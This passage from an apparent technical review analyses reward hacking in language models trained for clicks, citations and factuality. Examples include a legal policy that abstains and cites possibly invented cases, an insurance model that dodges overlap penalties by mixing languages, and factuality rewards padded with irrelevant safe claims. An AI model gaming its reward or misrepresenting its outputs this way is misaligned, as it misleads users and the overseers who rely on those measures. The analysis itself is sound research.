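The full reward evidently made answers depend more on the retrieved text. When the passages were irrelevant, the outcome-only policy was right 11 points more often. A clinician with a poor search engine might prefer it, but that depends on how the full-reward policy failed. It may have said that the evidence was insufficient, which was the desired behaviour, or it may have trusted the wrong passages, which would mean training had made it easier to mislead. A multiple-choice score counts both as errors.

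Even the fully trained policy's response to the diabetes question, which the researchers present as completely grounded, contains details that the reward could not have checked. The final answer recommends 10 mg of empagliflozin a day, but none of the three retrieved passages, as printed, includes that dose. The faithfulness term and the count of unsupported claims both cover only the evidence summary, so a policy could put invented details in the answer instead without affecting either measure.

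The order of the searches also suggests that the policy chose a drug before finding evidence for it. The guideline suggested adding a drug from either of two classes but named no particular drug. The policy's next query already included "empagliflozin". The policy then found a trial that supported this choice and cited it correctly, but never searched for evidence on the other class.

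## Text rewarded for clicks, search rank or citation counts

The medical and search policies could earn a main reward only by answering correctly. An advertisement has no correct answer, and if the reward is a text's effect on readers, an invented selling point can raise it directly.

### Advertisements trained on clicks

Meta offers advertisers a tool that writes several variations of their ad text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained AdLlama, a model for this tool, on click data. They started from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that already imitated good ads.

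Their reward model learned from advertisers who had tested several human-written texts for the same ad, with the same image and target audience. In each pair of texts, the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) counted as the better one. After training on about seven million pairs, the reward model picked the better text in 57 per cent of new pairs, where guessing would give 50. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization then trained the policy to maximise

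predicted appeal − β · KL penalty − α · length

The reward included a length penalty because the policy tended to write ads that were too long, but no term checked the ad against the product. The click data could have taught the policy to make false claims. Human-written ads that promise free delivery usually come from shops that offer it. If those ads drew more clicks, the reward model would probably favour the promise in any shop's ad, even if the shop charged for delivery.

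Jiang and colleagues ran into reward hacking. After a certain point in training, the reward kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. To choose which saved version of the model to use, they relied on a second reward model trained on different data and a small set of human preferences. But the second model also predicted clicks, so it could have given a high score to a false offer that readers liked. The remaining check was the advertiser, who knew the product but also profited from clicks. The advertiser had to select each variation before it ran and could edit it first.

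In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, AdLlama's click-through rate was 6.7 per cent higher than the imitation model's, at about 3.3 per cent of views compared with 3.1 per cent. Advertisers using AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more ad variations. The trial didn't measure unsupported claims, so it doesn't show whether they contributed to the higher click-through rate.

### Sales pitches, speeches and posts

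El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured both success and misrepresentation. They had two open eight-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen and Llama families, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, each of whom chose between two messages.

In one training method, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. The other method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Both methods select for whatever the audience likes, though neither is reinforcement learning of the kind described so far. The prompts included an instruction to stay true to the source, but nothing in the training enforced it. The audience could not penalise invented claims because it never saw the source.

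After training, GPT-4o graded messages about 1,024 new products, candidates and articles. It checked sales messages for unfair or deceptive practices. It checked speeches and posts for disinformation by looking for numbers that were missing from the source, which would catch an altered death toll but not an invented endorsement. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

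| Task | Model | Gain | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Success and misrepresentation usually rose together. Qwen's posts gained the most votes, and their rate of unsupported numbers nearly tripled. Llama's posts also became more popular, but their rate of unsupported numbers fell by more than a quarter. The figures for sales pitches rest on few cases, since Llama's increase is about three more flagged pitches in 1,024.

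The trade-off is less neat than it appears in the paper's abstract. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods, and the method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain raised deception by 5.7 per cent. The abstract's election figures also come from two different models. When El and Zou described the audience by age, sex, education and income instead of by biography, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18 per cent on average, but disinformation in elections did not change on average.

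In two clear inventions, a pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention, and a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78. In a separate test, people preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2 per cent of 925 choices, so the gain in appeal was not limited to simulated buyers. El and Zou suggest using their graders during training to suppress misrepresentation, but did not try it.

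### Pages rewritten to be cited

A generative engine is a search tool that retrieves web pages, writes an answer from them and cites the ones it used. Publishers who want more citations can rewrite their pages to suit it. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoGEO, a tool that does this rewriting. It compares pages an engine cited heavily with pages it barely used, turns the differences into writing rules, and applies the rules to other pages.

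One version of AutoGEO is a small policy trained with GRPO. Its reward is the sum of three scores, for visibility in the engine's answer, following the rules, and consistency with the original page. The consistency score depends on how many of the original's key points the rewrite keeps and how many it contradicts. Adding "recommended by experts" to a page that never mentions experts would not lower this score, because the addition removes no key point and contradicts none.

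In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) tested AutoGEO against a search platform over five rounds. They used prompted language models to rewrite the pages and run the platform's defence, and did not train a policy. In each round, the publisher saw the platform's previous defence and rewrote its pages, then the platform compared the old and new versions and updated its defence. The rewriting prompt asked the model to preserve factual content, but unsupported claims still accumulated when the platform relied on a standard defence.

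To measure the damage, Xu and colleagues define a hallucination cost:

cost = f · max(0, (s − 1)/4)

Here f is the share of rewrites with at least one unsupported claim, and s is the average severity of the problem in those rewrites, from 1 to 5. If 60 per cent of rewrites contain unsupported claims and their average severity is 3.8, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Claims of severity 1 add nothing to the penalty. The number of unsupported claims in a rewrite is not part of the formula, so six add no more to the penalty than one of equal severity.

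The grader, GPT-4o-mini, reads the search query, the original page and the rewrite. It counts the concrete details in the rewrite that it can't verify from the original and rates their severity. It also counts the facts that the original supports and the rewrite makes easier to find, such as a battery life moved from the bottom of the page to the top.

The proposed mechanism, verifiable-content rewards (VCR), gives credit for these supported facts. The platform calculates a suspicion score for each page:

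suspicion = match with suspicious patterns × size of edit − λ · min(cap, c · supported facts)

Here c is the credit per fact and λ sets the strength of the reward. The engine receives the least suspicious pages first, with a warning about the patterns, but the platform removes no pages. In one example, a rewritten page about earbuds earns credit for stating their battery life, sweat resistance and weight, all of which the original supports, but none for "industry-leading".

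VCR therefore mainly rewards supported claims. The score has no term for the number of unsupported claims, which raise suspicion only if they fit one of the patterns. The hallucination cost is measured but does not affect the score.

The worked example is a page about two video games, ARK and Roblox. Under a defence that used suspicion scores and warnings but gave no credit, the rewrite eventually described "over 100 unique dinosaurs" and elaborate cooperative building, and it made four to six unsupported claims. Under VCR, the rewrite of the same page made one. The hallucination cost was 0.42 under the first defence and 0.21 under VCR. These figures compare two defences rather than showing a fall over time, and they cover only one page and one query. The same grader awarded the credit and measured the difference.

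A broader comparison on shopping queries shows a smaller effect. A language model rated the factuality of rewritten pages at 0.820 out of 1 under VCR and 0.778 under the defence without credit. VCR also did far better on the main score in Xu and colleagues' experiments, at 16.6 points against 0.7 on the same queries, but that score doesn't measure whether the pages are true. It is the sum of the visibility that the defence takes away from rewritten pages and the change in publishers' exposure relative to no rewriting.

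The credit worked only alongside the penalty. Without the suspicion patterns, publishers collected the credit, the platform did nothing about manipulation, and the main score turned negative. The score also fell when a publisher knew the rule and optimised against it, but VCR still scored well above the defence without credit.

In another test, the publisher created an extra web page that backed up its fabrications, and the grader checked claims against that page instead of the original. The grader then missed many unsupported claims. A support term evidently needs a source that the writer can't alter. The original page only partly meets this condition, because the publisher wrote it too, and a false statement in it can earn credit when the rewrite makes it more prominent. Splitting one fact into several can also earn extra credit, up to the cap.

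### Legal answers rewarded for their style

The publishers above wanted to be cited. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, instead paid a policy for citing. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions, using the reward

1.0 · citations + 0.7 · legal jargon + 0.3 · length

The reward was the sum of three counts, each standardised against the untrained model's responses and capped at three standard deviations. Correct answers and genuine citations received no extra reward.

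| Measure on 320 questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with an answer in the required format | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Correct answers, out of those given | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The model mostly stopped answering. The missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy, since 0.109 × 0.657 is about 0.072. Accuracy among the answers it did give rose, but this was measured on only about 35 answers, and it fell on a smaller test set.

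Sahoo and Shenk call the behaviour strategic abstention, and they argue formally that a policy loses nothing by withholding an answer if the reward counts only surface features. However, truncation is a simpler explanation and may account for some or all of the collapse. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and the program cut every response off at 256 tokens. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. Responses grew from 136 tokens early in training to an average of 250 in the second half, so many probably hit the limit before reaching the answer line. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers have not done this. In either case, the policy exploited the reward for style. A policy can also exploit a support reward by refusing to answer, but this experiment did not use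 a support reward.

It was hard to tell from their form whether the citations were real. In the smaller test, a program extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses. All 12 passed a plausibility check, which required only that each party's name have at least three letters. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times. "Bowers v. Hardy" resembles the real case Bowers v. Hardwick. Some of the others may be real cases with shortened names, so not all 12 were necessarily invented.

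Sahoo and Shenk propose counting only citations that appear in a case-law database, but they did not test this. The change would avoid rewarding citations to cases that don't exist, but it would still reward citations to real cases with no bearing on the question, and responses that never reach an answer. They also propose penalising missing answers separately, asking for the answer first, and ending the length reward below the token limit, but did not test these changes either.

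### Adding a support term to a reward for appeal

AdLlama, the models in *Moloch's Bargain* and the legal policy were all trained without a reward term for whether claims were supported, so at most they show why one might be needed. The generative-engine experiment tested a bonus for supported claims, but on prompted models, so it can't show what a policy would learn to exploit over thousands of updates.

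Two other experiments trained policies with both kinds of reward. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that gives a response 1 plus a reward for good writing if the grader finds no unsupported passage. Otherwise the response earns no writing reward and receives a penalty equal to the unsupported share of its text. The gate produced fewer unsupported summaries than adding the two rewards did, but slightly more unsupported answers to questions and worse creative writing. These rates of unsupported text came from the grader used in training, which had found only 61 per cent of the summaries with unsupported content in a test set labelled by people.

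The closest test of rewarding text for both supported claims and clicks comes from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. In *Beyond Quality*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a policy called DIVER to write several headlines for each ad. Its reward is the average of five scores, for diversity, faithfulness, predicted clicks, the number of headlines and correct formatting. The faithfulness score is the share of headlines that a grader rates above a threshold for agreement with the ad's content.

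With N headlines, each one that drops below the threshold lowers the reward by 1/(5N). An invention that raises a headline's predicted click score by d adds d/(5N). Assuming the click score is a probability, d is less than 1, so the gain from extra clicks is always smaller than the penalty for failing the check. Exaggeration that stays above the threshold carries no penalty.

Wang and colleagues then retrained the policy with one score removed at a time. They measured faithfulness with a natural language inference model not used in training, and relevance partly by word overlap (Rouge-1).

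| Training | Faithfulness | Word overlap | Styles covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 73.2 | 18.5 | 57.0% |
| All five rewards | 76.7 | 16.7 | 63.4% |
| Without the faithfulness reward | 75.1 | 12.4 | 39.4% |
| Without the click reward | 76.2 | 17.0 | 46.7% |

Removing the support term lowered faithfulness by 1.6 points and made the headlines less relevant, so the term seems to help. The full system, which includes the term, still raised click-through rates by 1.4 per cent on the live platform.

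But the term had little exploitation to correct. Even without it, the policy was more faithful after reinforcement learning than before, and removing the click reward did not make the headlines more faithful. DIVER shows that a support term can work alongside a click reward. It doesn't show that such a term would stop a policy from inventing claims once it had learned to do so for clicks, and none of the other experiments tested that.

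## Summaries rewarded for following from the document

In the Xiaohongshu headline experiment, faithfulness was one of five rewards. In an earlier experiment at Google, Roit, Ferret and colleagues trained summarisers with a grader's verdict on faithfulness as the only reward, plus a penalty for drifting from the starting model (*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, 2023).

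### An entailment classifier as the reward

A document entails a statement if anyone who accepts the document has to accept the statement too. One article in the experiment reported a recent fall in a company's earnings and mentioned a warning from the year before. A conventionally trained model summarised this as a fall in profits for the second year in a row. That may be true, but the article doesn't entail it.

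The grader is a language model with 11 billion parameters, trained on pairs of texts labelled for entailment. It reads the document and the summary, then outputs 1 if the document entails the summary and 0 otherwise. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the grader assigns to 1. A summary with a 90 per cent probability of entailment scores −0.1, one at 50 per cent scores −0.7, and one at 1 per cent scores −4.6.

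A single verdict covers the whole summary, so safe claims can't offset an invented one. But the document must also support every extra detail, so on its own this reward favours summaries that contain very little.

The KL penalty has to prevent that. The reward for a summary is

(1 − α) · log P(entailed) − α · log [P(summary under policy) / P(summary under starting model)]

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the anchor. The starting model learned from human-written summaries, so a policy that stays close to it will go on reporting the main event. In this set-up, the KL penalty does the job that a main reward does elsewhere.

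The ideal policy favours summaries that are likely to be entailed more strongly when α is smaller. It multiplies each summary's original probability by P(entailed) raised to the power (1 − α)/α, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Roit and colleagues used α = 0.1, which makes the exponent 9, and α = 0.2, which makes it 4. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two versions of a summary. One names the place where an event happened and has a 0.5 probability of entailment, while the other omits the place and has a 0.9 probability. The ideal policy writes the vaguer version about 200 times as often at α = 0.1, and about ten times as often at α = 0.2.

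### More support, fewer details

The main tests used XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC articles. Its makers removed the first sentence of each article and treated it as a summary of the rest. That sentence often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article. Roit and colleagues cite an earlier count in which the remaining text entailed only 20 per cent of these summaries. A model that imitates them learns to add details that are not in the article.

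The table compares four models of the same size. The first imitated the XSum summaries. For the second, the researchers used the grader to discard the 40 per cent of training examples that failed the entailment test. The other two are the policies trained with reinforcement learning, which also differ in how randomly they sampled words. The human ratings cover 100 articles, with three raters for each summary.

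| Measure | Imitation | Imitation, filtered data | Policy, α = 0.1 | Policy, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training grader accepts | 63.9% | 74.5% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Q² score | 41.1 | 43.0 | 54.8 | 48.4 |
| People: fully supported | 27.3% | 31.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| People: captures the main idea | 61.6% | 61.3% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| People: concise | 35.0% | 34.3% | 61.0% | 45.3% |
| Summary words found in the article | 68.9% | 69.2% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
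| Length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| Overlap with XSum summary (Rouge-1) | 45.3 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 44.8 |

Q² is a held-out grader that checks a summary by generating questions about it and comparing answers. Q² scores and human ratings both show that support rose, though by much less than the training grader's scores suggest. The training grader was far more useful as a reward than as a filter. Filtering raised the human support rating by 4 points, which is within the margin of error, while using the grader as a reward raised it by 29 points for the policy with the weaker anchor.

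Even so, people rejected 43 per cent of that policy's summaries, while the training grader rejected only 5 per cent. Roit and colleagues examined the 39 summaries that most raters rejected. The fault in 28 of them was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or job. For example, one article mentioned a Kevin O'Malley without giving his occupation, and the summary called him an ambassador. He did hold such a post, so the claim was true, but the article did not support it. The grader accepted most of these additions, possibly because it too relied on background knowledge.

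The policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit these misses. Between the imitation model and the weakly anchored policy, the grader's rejections fell by 31 points and people's fell by 29. The policy seems to have removed the errors that the grader could detect and left the rest about as common as before. With the stronger anchor, the drops were 19 and 12 points, but on 100 articles the larger gap could be chance.

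The lower rows of the table show the drawbacks. Summaries became shorter and took more of their words from the article. A measure of the length of copied runs rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 words, so the policy was not copying whole passages. To see how summaries began to pass the grader's check, the researchers studied 60 cases in which the grader's verdict had changed during training with the stronger anchor. In 27, the policy had dropped a detail, such as the suspected offence in a report of two arrests. In 13, it had replaced something specific with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. In another 16, it had changed the main claim.

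Readers mostly rated the summaries well for main idea and conciseness. But the conciseness question favoured omission, because a summary counted as concise only if it left out everything that wasn't central, and no question would have lowered a summary's rating for omitting a useful secondary fact. The ratings therefore show that the policy kept the main event, but give little information about what else it left out. For one-sentence summaries the loss is probably small. The drop in Rouge-1 is also less worrying than it looks, because people found only 23.6 per cent of XSum's own summaries fully supported, and a policy that stops inventing claims will resemble those summaries less.

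Reddit posts left less room for improvement because the imitation model already passed the entailment test 94.1 per cent of the time. The policy with the weaker anchor raised this to 99.4 per cent while shortening summaries by about one token. An existing summariser trained on human preferences reached 94.6 per cent, about the same as the imitation model, with summaries ten tokens longer.

The KL penalty can only preserve qualities that the starting model already has, and in one case it failed to stop summaries from getting much shorter. When Roit and colleagues trained three sizes of model with identical settings, the smallest, with 220 million parameters, learned to write summaries about half as long as the originals. The two larger ones barely changed length. One explanation they suggest is that a small starting model gives uninformative summaries a relatively high probability, so the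 penalty does little to discourage them.

Copying is the other easy way to satisfy such a reward. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) had already measured how copying affects faithfulness. It took a summariser trained on CNN/Daily Mail, a set of news articles with bullet-point highlights, and changed only a setting that encouraged or discouraged runs of words from the article. People judged 94.8 per cent of sampled sentences faithful when copying was encouraged, 91.2 per cent with no intervention, 87.0 per cent when copying was mildly discouraged and 76.7 per cent when it was strongly discouraged. Copied text rarely adds anything to the source, whereas each rewording can introduce an error. One article reported that a zoo's panda cub had made his debut on a Wednesday in a five-minute live stream,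 and the most heavily reworded summary said the cub was born that Wednesday, in a birth lasting five minutes. Copying therefore raises a faithfulness score even if the grader never errs, which makes it a reward gap. Dreyer and colleagues compare a faithful copy to high precision with low recall. They propose a combined score that gives rewording half the weight of faithfulness. Under this score, the most faithful of five models on these articles, which copied almost everything, drops to third place.

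### One penalty after another

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, ran into copying as soon as it trained a model for insurance, where an invented policy term can create a legal liability. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting models, INS-S1, and four successive versions of the reward used to stop them inventing things.

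The first version based the reward on HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, a classifier made by Vectara. HHEM scores a summary from 0 to 1 for agreement with its source, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The policy began copying text from the prompt word for word.

GRPO, which the team used to train its 32-billion-parameter model, may have strengthened the incentive to copy. That model started from Qwen3-32B, whose summaries HHEM already accepts about 97 per cent of the time, so in many groups every sampled summary would pass. If the reward used the raw score, GRPO's normalisation could turn the small gap between a careful paraphrase scoring 0.95 and a copy scoring 0.99 into a strong preference for the copy.

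The second version added a penalty for excessive n-gram overlap, meaning too many word sequences shared with the source. The policy responded by mixing Chinese and English, which avoids the penalty by breaking up those sequences. For example, the sentence "The insurer pays the benefit within thirty days of receiving the documents" contains eight sequences of five words, and putting "benefit" and "receiving" into Chinese breaks all eight. A program that counts such sequences would detect no copying, although to a reader the sentence is still a copy.

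A third version therefore required the policy to keep to one language. The policy then produced repetitive structural patterns instead of mixing languages. Zhu and colleagues give no example of these patterns, but a fixed sentence template is a plausible one, since wording that has passed the grader once is likely to pass again. The fourth version penalised repetitive patterns, and the team lists no later exploits.

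This sequence is a clear example of shifted hacking. Each penalty targeted the last exploit but left the underlying incentive in place, so the policy moved to the next easiest way of staying close to the source. The order of the exploits also fits the rule from Lyu and colleagues about which flaws a policy exploits first. Any language model can copy, and a copy nearly always passes. Mixed-language text is rarer, so it became worth reinforcing only after copying was penalised.

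Zhu and colleagues describe each version in a line or two and give no scores for the intermediate models, so readers can't tell how far each penalty reduced the behaviour it targeted. HHEM was probably not the only grader. For open-ended questions, the team also used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reward faithfulness and penalise mechanical copying and a robotic tone. A shorter account, AntTech's *How Reinforcement Learning Cuts Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes a language-model judge as the core reward and mentions that the weights were adjusted repeatedly.

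### The final hallucination rate

With all four terms in place, HHEM flagged 0.6 per cent of the model's summaries, down from 2.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B.

| Measure | Qwen3-32B | INS-S1-32B with HHEM reward |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM hallucination rate | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Insurance benchmark | 78.67 | 87.42 |
| Average over general benchmarks | 79.25 | 78.70 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 71.67 | 71.72 |
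| Programming (Codeforces) | 80.91 | 79.13 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 86.27 | 86.10 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 89.29 | 88.88 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 66.64 | 65.44 |

The average drop of 0.55 points is small, but it reflects all the insurance training as well as the hallucination reward. In the paper's main results, however, INS-S1-32B scores 0.86 points above Qwen3-32B on the general average, and 76.4 on AIME 2025, compared with 71.7 in the table above. The two sets of results apparently describe different versions of the model. If the HHEM reward is the difference between them, it lowered the general average by about 1.4 points. A support reward is most likely to harm the summaries themselves, for example by making them omit key points or use stilted wording, and none of these benchmarks measures that.

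The bigger weakness is that HHEM both supplied the reward and measured the result, so the result can't show whether the policy learned to exploit HHEM's mistakes. The first of the three exploits, for example, would have earned an excellent score. In the notes to its *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which ranks models by HHEM, Vectara agrees that a model that only copied would have a hallucination rate of zero. It advises against using the score alone, and adds that none of the ranked models was trained on HHEM's output. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Vectara researchers, cited the limitations of current hallucination detectors as their reason for building a new grader.

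The Google experiment suggests how far off such a figure can be. The weakly anchored policy had an error rate of 5 per cent according to its training grader, but 43 per cent according to human raters. The same ratio may not apply here, because HHEM may well be a better grader than the one from 2023 and the raters in the Google experiment were strict. But without human ratings or a held-out grader's scores for the same summaries, there is no way to tell how many unsupported claims the 0.6 per cent leaves out.

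The test documents also resembled some of the training data. The leaderboard used short articles, mostly from CNN/Daily Mail, which Zhu and colleagues had included in their training data for summaries. The leaderboard calculated its rates on 831 documents, so 0.6 per cent is about five flagged summaries and 2.8 per cent is about 23, which is a real difference. The runner-up, at 0.7 per cent, had only one more flagged summary than the leader.

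Vectara later replaced the test set with more than 7,700 articles, some very long and technical, after the top models had bunched together on the old one. The ranking changed considerably. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite took first place even though its rate rose from 2.9 to 3.3 per cent, while GPT-5, which had scored 1.4 per cent on the old set with its high reasoning setting, was above 10 per cent on the new one. A very low rate on short news articles is evidently a poor predictor of the rate on harder documents.

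INS-S1-32B's low rate probably didn't come from refusing requests or writing shorter summaries. The August 2025 leaderboard lists an Ant Group model called Finix-S1-32B, also at 0.6 per cent, which is likely to be INS-S1-32B or a close relative. It answered 99.8 per cent of requests, and its summaries averaged 87 words, against 82 for Qwen3-32B.

Evidence from outside HHEM also shows an improvement, though a smaller one than the headline figure. In a blind comparison on real customer questions, the 235-billion-parameter INS-S1 was factual 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 89.6 per cent for a Qwen3 model of the same size, after both had received the same kind of business fine-tuning. This gain reflects the whole training programme. Before any reinforcement learning, supervised examples, including practice at refusing when evidence is missing, had raised a smaller model's factuality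 score from 74.8 to 88.4.

### Tuning a trade-off or patching exploits

Roit and colleagues expected copying and loss of detail, so they measured both and looked for an acceptable balance. Their KL penalty penalises any departure from the starting model, including unforeseen ones. It would have discouraged mixed-language summaries without a rule about languages, but it also penalises improvements. The stronger penalty kept length and wording close to the starting model's but lost more than half of the gain in human-rated support.

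The penalties in INS-S1 are narrower. Each is simple to add, and they leave the model free to change in every respect they don't cover, which may be part of how it reached such a low rate. But someone has to notice an exploit before writing a penalty for it. Copied passages, mixed languages and repeated patterns are obvious to anyone who reads the output, while a summary that leaves out an exclusion from an insurance policy still reads well. HHEM would accept that summary, and none of the four terms rewards the model for including the exclusion.

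## Meta's reward for factual long answers and an independent rerun

The graders in the previous section checked a summary against its source document. A question such as "Who is Leon Wildes?" comes without a document, so the grader has to search for evidence, and it measures factuality instead of faithfulness. The question also has no fixed list of what the answer should contain, so a policy can drop facts or swap them for others without failing any check.

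Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built a reward for factual long answers at Meta. They had noticed that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, mostly about mathematics and programming, made a larger share of unsupported claims than models without that training. Across six sets of questions, web evidence supported 38.3 per cent of the claims made by one such reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and 51.4 per cent of those made by Qwen 2.5 32B, a model of the same size without the training. Two DeepSeek models differed by about ten points in the same direction.

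Training with Meta's reward raised precision by 23 points. In October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reran the method alongside four others and found almost no gain from any of them. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the rerun used only about a tenth of the original training for Meta's method.

### Counting supported claims

Both papers count claims with VeriScore, a grader that Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) introduced in *VERISCORE*. A language model goes through the answer one sentence at a time, with up to three earlier sentences and one later one for context, and lists the verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state, with the details that identify it. VeriScore skips advice, opinions, fiction and comparisons such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape", whereas older graders such as FActScore try to check everything, as *VeriFastScore*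 (2025) points out. A program then sends each claim to Google and keeps up to ten results, and a second model decides whether they support every part of the claim.

Song and colleagues first allowed three verdicts: supported, contradicted and inconclusive. When people judged 320 claims against the search results, they found 176 supported, nine contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because there were so few contradictions, Song and colleagues merged the last two verdicts into "unsupported". A true claim for which Google returned no evidence therefore counts the same as a false one.

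*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the procedure used about 33 searches and 336,000 tokens of model input per answer. Meta's training run scored four answers to each of about 4,000 questions, which at that rate would take about half a million searches. The original program took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the searches and model calls in parallel, with 32 GPUs set aside for the grader.

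### Three terms in one reward

Let T be the number of claims in an answer and F the number that the search results support. The reward is

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · relevance

unless the response breaks the required format, which earns −1. The first term is precision, slightly smoothed. The second pays for detail, with less for each further claim. Relevance is 1 or 0. To decide it, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also the model that the policy started from, writes its own answer to the question and then judges which of the two is better. Its instructions say that the judgement need not focus on factuality and that it should not try to verify any facts.

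Only the relevance term depends on whether the answer is useful to the person who asked, so it is the closest thing here to a main reward, but it is a small part of the total. With μ = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, an irrelevant answer loses at most 0.1, while the precision term can approach 1.

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also changes what the policy gains by writing more. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, had warned that a model can get very high precision by writing only the one statement it is most confident about. Here, one supported claim out of one earns just 0.5, while nine out of nine earn 0.9. If the policy adds a claim that has probability p of being supported, the expected value of the first term rises whenever

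p > F/(T + 1)

A new claim raises the score on average if its chance of being supported is higher than the current score. A policy that knows little about a subject has a low score, so almost any safe claim will raise it.

Suppose an answer about an obscure lawyer makes ten claims and the evidence supports six. The precision term is 6/11, or 0.55. Adding four true remarks about immigration law in general would raise it to 10/15, or 0.67. Even if the answer lost its relevance verdict because of those remarks, its reward would still be higher, because it would gain 0.12 and lose 0.10. Adding twenty such remarks instead of four would raise the precision term to 0.84.

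Training uses Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. A relevance verdict worth 0.1 therefore keeps that value, unlike the small weight in the brevity experiment by Li and colleagues.

### What each term did

Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on its own answers to 3,000 questions, keeping the most precise of ten attempts at each. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with different combinations of the three terms. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's answer to the untrained model's.

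| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

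Using precision alone as the penalty cut unsupported claims by more than half without reducing the answers to a few safe facts. However, GPT-4o rated the untrained model's answers higher more than half the time.

A question about Leon Wildes from an early experiment shows how both can happen. The policy answered that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. If it made one claim about Wildes and 30 about the law, all supported, the precision term would be 31/32, or 0.97. An answer that discussed only Wildes, with seven of its twelve claims supported, would score 0.54.

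Adding the detail term raised precision by another 4.8 points, but only because supported claims rose from 30.0 to 38.3, while unsupported claims went from 10.1 to 10.5. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. The detail term can hardly have caused the whole change directly, because at λ = 0.01 the extra supported claims add about 0.002 to the reward, whereas the precision term adds about 0.04 for the same shift. Some of the difference may be chance, since the paper gives a single figure for each setting.

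Replacing the detail term with the relevance verdict raised the win rate to 54.4 per cent, and precision was only 1.6 points lower than when precision alone was rewarded. Chen and colleagues made this version their main model. The verdict is worth only 0.1, and four filler sentences can outweigh it. It probably had so much effect because the training questions included many everyday ones, such as how credit card interest works, on which the model presumably knew plenty. Four answers to such a question probably differ little in precision, so the verdict determines which of them training reinforces.

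With the larger detail weight, the win rate again fell below half. Unsupported claims also rose to 17.0 per answer, more than 50% above the main model's count. Precision barely changed because supported claims increased too.

Fine-tuning alone accounted for nearly half of the main model's gain in precision, raising it to 55.9 per cent, but it cut supported claims to 17.5 per answer. Reinforcement learning added the remaining 12 points and raised the number of supported claims above its level before fine-tuning.

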